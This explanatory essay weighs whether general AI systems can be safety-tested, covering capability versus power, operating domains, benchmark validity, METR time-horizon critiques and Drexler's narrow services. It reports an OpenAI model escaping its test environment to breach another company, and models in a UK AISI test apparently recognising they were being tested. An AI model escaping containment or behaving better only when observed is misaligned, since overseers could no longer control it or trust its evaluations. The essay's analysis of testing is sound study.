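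Their main argument about safety is that people confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on whether people let it spend money, run experiments or give instructions. However capable AI becomes, they argue, people can choose to keep it as a tool under human oversight. They also think companies have strong business reasons to do so, and that governments can add to those reasons where necessary.

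OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives them some support. The company limited which users could reach Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitoring that raised computing costs by about 20%, according to Constantin. It was willing to pay a good deal for oversight, although it did so after a breach.

They doubt that AI will be able to improve itself without limit, since progress also depends on computing power, money and data from the real world. But they concede to the safety researchers that they could be wrong, and they want an early warning system for such self-improvement. They say no definition of AGI would provide one, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. Anthropic's threshold is an attempt at the kind of warning they recommend.

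The Hugging Face breach is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Nobody at OpenAI decided to give a model power over another company's computers. The model used its capability to escape its test environment and gain that power. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the environment was badly designed, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for released products would have prevented the breach. But engineers must know what a model can do before they can design a strong enough environment for it, and in this case they found out too late.

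## Can a system with no fixed purpose be tested for safety?

OpenAI could check whether GPT-6 Astra was able to break into a well-protected browser. A hospital, a school and a bank want to know whether Astra is safe for them to use, which is a different question. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can answer this kind of question for a system meant to do everything. Their argument doesn't rely on the history of eugenics, so people who reject the TESCREAL thesis still have to respond to it.

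### The argument from engineering

Gebru and Torres summarise the argument in their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints. Engineers have standard ways to evaluate systems with specific applications, they write, but "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". The reasoning has three steps:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know what people will use it for and its normal operating conditions.
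2. A system meant to do any task in any environment has no stated uses and no normal operating conditions.
3. Engineers therefore cannot properly test whether such a system is safe.

A bridge's load rating shows why the opening premise is plausible. An engineer who rates a bridge for 20-tonne lorries can calculate the strain from the heaviest permitted traffic in the strongest expected wind. The rating doesn't show that the bridge is safe for a 40-tonne lorry. Regulators likewise approve a drug for a particular condition, dose and group of patients, and a trial in adults with high blood pressure doesn't show that the drug is safe for babies.

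Medicine also shows that the premise can be too strict. Doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions that the regulator never considered, and the law generally allows it. But a trained person takes responsibility for each prescription, while most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no comparable training.

Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised for summarising academic papers, solving mathematics problems and more. Globaia reports that Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. This is good evidence that Meta promised too much, but weaker evidence that nobody could have tested Galactica, since members of the public found the fault within those three days.

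Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres also say the enormous datasets behind such models make the problem worse, because developers are less likely to document or understand what is in them. A tester who doesn't know what data a model was trained on has fewer clues about where it will fail.

### Khlaaf's operating domain

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf had already made a more detailed argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). It centres on the operational design domain, a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. No regulator certifies "vehicles" in general; aviation regulators, for example, certify particular aircraft designs.

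Khlaaf distinguishes a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from a risk, which also includes how likely and how severe the harm is. Suppose a model gives the wrong drug dose in one answer out of 1,000. A hospital that acts on 5,000 of its answers a day should expect five wrong doses a day, and some could kill. If a novelist uses the same model to research a thriller, a wrong dose would probably cause only a factual error in the book. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to determine how risky the model is.

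She also objects when AI developers equate safety with alignment, which means making a system do what people intend. Safety engineers ask what harm a system could do even when it works as intended. For example, a car that goes as fast as its driver wants may still kill a pedestrian.

Khlaaf calls evaluating general models "intractable" because they have so many possible uses. But her remedy is milder than Gebru and Torres's. She recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, covering who will use the system, how they will access it and which groups it might harm. A hospital could then assess Astra for summarising patients' notes, even if nobody could assess it for every possible use.

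Other safety engineers also insist on a stated context. In the nuclear, defence and car industries, companies have long presented safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "to operate in a given context", as *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) puts it. Every safety case should describe where the system will operate, according to Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*

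However, a stated domain does little to stop deliberate misuse, because a criminal who gets hold of the hospital's model will use it for purposes other than patients' notes.

### Testing for a named hazard

Safety researchers can reply that a tester doesn't need a list of uses to look for a particular danger. A toxicologist can find out that a solvent is poisonous without knowing whether it will go into paint or glue. Capability evaluations work similarly. OpenAI's testers wanted to know whether Astra could attack well-protected software, and the answer did not depend on whether customers would use Astra for homework or accounts.

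This reply shows that the opening premise is not true of all safety testing. But while a model that breaks into the browser has shown that it can do so, a model that fails may have had poor instructions or too little time, and it may have another dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that no set of hazard tests could show that a general system is safe for every use. Capability thresholds require only evidence that a system has a specific dangerous ability.

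Some harms also depend on how an organisation uses a model. Suppose two companies buy the same program to rank job applications. One has a recruiter read every application, while the other automatically rejects the bottom half. Any bias in the program will do far more damage at the second company, and testing the program alone would not reveal this. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute therefore argues that even well-run model evaluations are not enough, and that risk assessments should include the organisation around the system. It adds that the people who know how to prevent such harms often work outside the companies that develop the models.

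### A review of 445 benchmarks

A hazard test can also fail to measure the hazard. Raji and colleagues had criticised the construct validity of a few famous benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such problems are. The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model helped cut them to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered the same questions about each.

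| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |

Even among the papers that gave a definition, almost half defined something whose meaning is contested. Bean and colleagues mention "harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks. They also found that at least 27% of the benchmarks included material partly because it was easy to get, which can distort results in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers.

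One person did most of the assessment of each paper in the review, and when a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, the two agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many tests of dangerous abilities, so it cannot show that those tests are bad. But if nearly half of the benchmarks at leading conferences were presented without evidence of validity, outsiders have good reason to ask companies for such evidence too.

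Validity matters more for some hazards than for others. When Astra took control of a test computer through its browser, it did what the testers were worried about. But nobody can responsibly let a model help someone make a biological weapon, so testers have to use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and then argue that success on these predicts success at the real task.

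One way to check the substitutes is to compare them with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that tests of one ability should agree with one another and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities. The second property is called discriminant validity. If three tests of biological skill correlated no more closely with each other than with a mathematics test, they might mostly be measuring how good a model is overall.

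### Criticisms of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, which rates AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete, has attracted especially detailed criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects mainly to the human times. METR had only about three successful human attempts per task for the main group of tasks in its 2025 paper. It recruited people largely through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. These recruits also lacked the background of someone who does the work as a job. When METR tried some problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired, so a "five-hour task" might take an expert one hour.

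Witkin adds that about a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on had public solutions, which models could have seen in training. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025.

METR concedes much of this. In January, Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main creators, set out its limits for METR (2026). He wrote that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, could be anywhere from under 2 hours to more than 20. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new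 employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

Kwa still defends the main finding, the rate at which time horizons grow. If the human completion times were all twice as long as they should be, horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours would really be 1, 2 and 4 hours, and they would double at the same rate. Witkin replies that the errors may not be the same for every task. Suppose the times for short tasks are right, but experts could do the "8-hour" tasks in 4 hours. A rise from 2 hours to 8 would then be one doubling instead of two, and progress would have been half as fast as it looked. Kwa acknowledges a version of this problem, since METR had only estimates, not measured human times, for most of its longer tasks.

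*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports METR on the trend and Witkin on the individual numbers. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were consistently slower or faster than typical by about as much as individuals differ from one another. The trend could change too if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which the reanalysis could not rule out.

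An error that large would matter to anyone using time horizons as a legal limit. The proposal would halt development at a horizon of two months, but a model measured at two months might have a true horizon of less than one month or more than four and a half.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

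METR has kept revising the measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks in January, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. By May it was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on programming, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor, who doubts that AGI is a milestone, welcomed the broader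 tasks but said much more work was needed.

So time horizons are better evidence of how fast AI is improving at software than of what a given model can safely do. METR's critics have shown that its numbers are rough, but they haven't disproved the growth.

### Who chooses the hazards?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that choosing which hazards to test for is a value judgement, so better tests would not settle it. For example, a team with ten weeks to test a model before its release could spend all ten on cyberattack risks, or it could spend two of them finding out whether the model gives worse medical advice in Amharic than in English.

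Bridge safety also depends on value judgements, such as what chance of collapse is acceptable and whether noise for the neighbours counts as a harm. The need for such judgements doesn't distinguish general systems from well-scoped ones. It doesn't make the results subjective either, since Astra could break into the browser regardless of how important anyone thinks browsers are. The critics' objection is stronger when it concerns who makes the judgements. Elected governments usually set the rules for bridges, while AI companies still choose many of the hazards in their own tests.

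### When a model recognises a test

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a report on an AI model's harmful conduct during a test the institute had run in July. When the institute repeated the scenario, newer models behaved harmfully less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested.

The incident supports the critics because even a specialist government body did not foresee everything a general system might do in a test. The newer models' remarks also call for caution, since a model that recognises a test might behave better there than elsewhere, which makes reassuring results harder to trust than alarming ones. Still, the institute found a specific kind of misconduct, repeated the conditions and compared several models, all without a list of their intended uses, so safety researchers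 can fairly call the test useful.

Products with a fixed purpose can also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators knew what the cars were for, but their tests did not detect the cheating. Researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, which suggests that AI testers should also examine how models behave in real use.

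### Well-scoped systems and Drexler's services

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI. Lesan AI's translation software for Ethiopian languages is one example. Testers can give the software sentences in a known language and ask fluent speakers to check the translations. If it works for news articles but not for medical consent forms, the company can tell hospitals not to use it.

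Some safety researchers also want to give up the single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services". People would have a large collection of services instead of one machine that pursues its own long-term goals. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources, deliver the result and stop. For example, one service might design a circuit and another check the design for faults.

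Drexler thought that even AI research could work this way. Some services would help people develop new services, so progress could become very fast without any one machine rewriting itself. He also distinguished what a system knows from what it does. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world to make sense of a joke or a contract, but its only task is to translate.

Both proposals would replace one general agent with parts that people can test separately, but Drexler's is more ambitious. He wanted the services together to cover almost everything people might want from AGI, including inventing new services. Gebru and Torres also object to the energy very large models use and to the concentration of power in a few companies, and a complete collection of services could have both problems.

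Aguirre makes a related proposal in *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks that controllable "Tool AI" could provide almost everything people want without AGI.

### The demand for general systems

The main practical obstacle is that customers like general systems. A small charity may need help with both a grant application and a broken spreadsheet, and it is unlikely to buy a separate system for each. Employers also pay people to deal with unforeseen problems, and a system that can do only the tasks on a list is much less useful for that work.

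Investors may prefer general systems even where narrower ones are better. According to Globaia, Lesan's chief technology officer said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. Yet research from 2023 found that large general models performed poorly in the languages Lesan served.

Demand for a product doesn't show that it should be sold. Builders liked asbestos because it was cheap and resisted fire, but many governments banned it anyway. A law against unscoped AI would be harder to write, because even a stated scope can be wide. Translation is a single task, but people may want to translate anything from a love letter to the instructions for a nuclear power station.

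One compromise is to put a general model inside a product with a narrow purpose, such as software that turns a doctor's dictation into notes. The hospital can test the product in the conditions where its doctors will use it, as Khlaaf recommends. But the model inside may still be able to write cyberattacks, and somebody may find a way around the product's restrictions. The hospital's tests of the product and the developer's hazard tests of the model therefore check different things, and both are needed.

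### Can narrow systems be dangerous together?

A system with a narrow purpose can still be dangerous. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they changed a program for finding medicines so that it looked for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including a known nerve agent. But because the program's purpose was clear, the researchers could see which misuse to check for.

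Narrow systems are harder to predict in combination. Suppose a company sells separate services for finding personal information, writing persuasive messages, imitating voices and transferring money. Each might pass a sensible test of its own, but a customer who connects them to a service that makes plans could automate fraud.

Testing every combination of services quickly becomes impractical. Twenty services can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all. Most would be harmless or useless, so testers could concentrate on services that handle money, run code or control equipment. They would also need to know which services customers were connecting.

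Drexler recognised that people could assemble general agents out of services, but he thought they would gain little from it. The demand for systems that can handle unforeseen problems suggests that many would try. Well-scoped services would therefore need limits on which other services they could call, and somebody would have to enforce those limits on customers who find it more convenient to connect everything.
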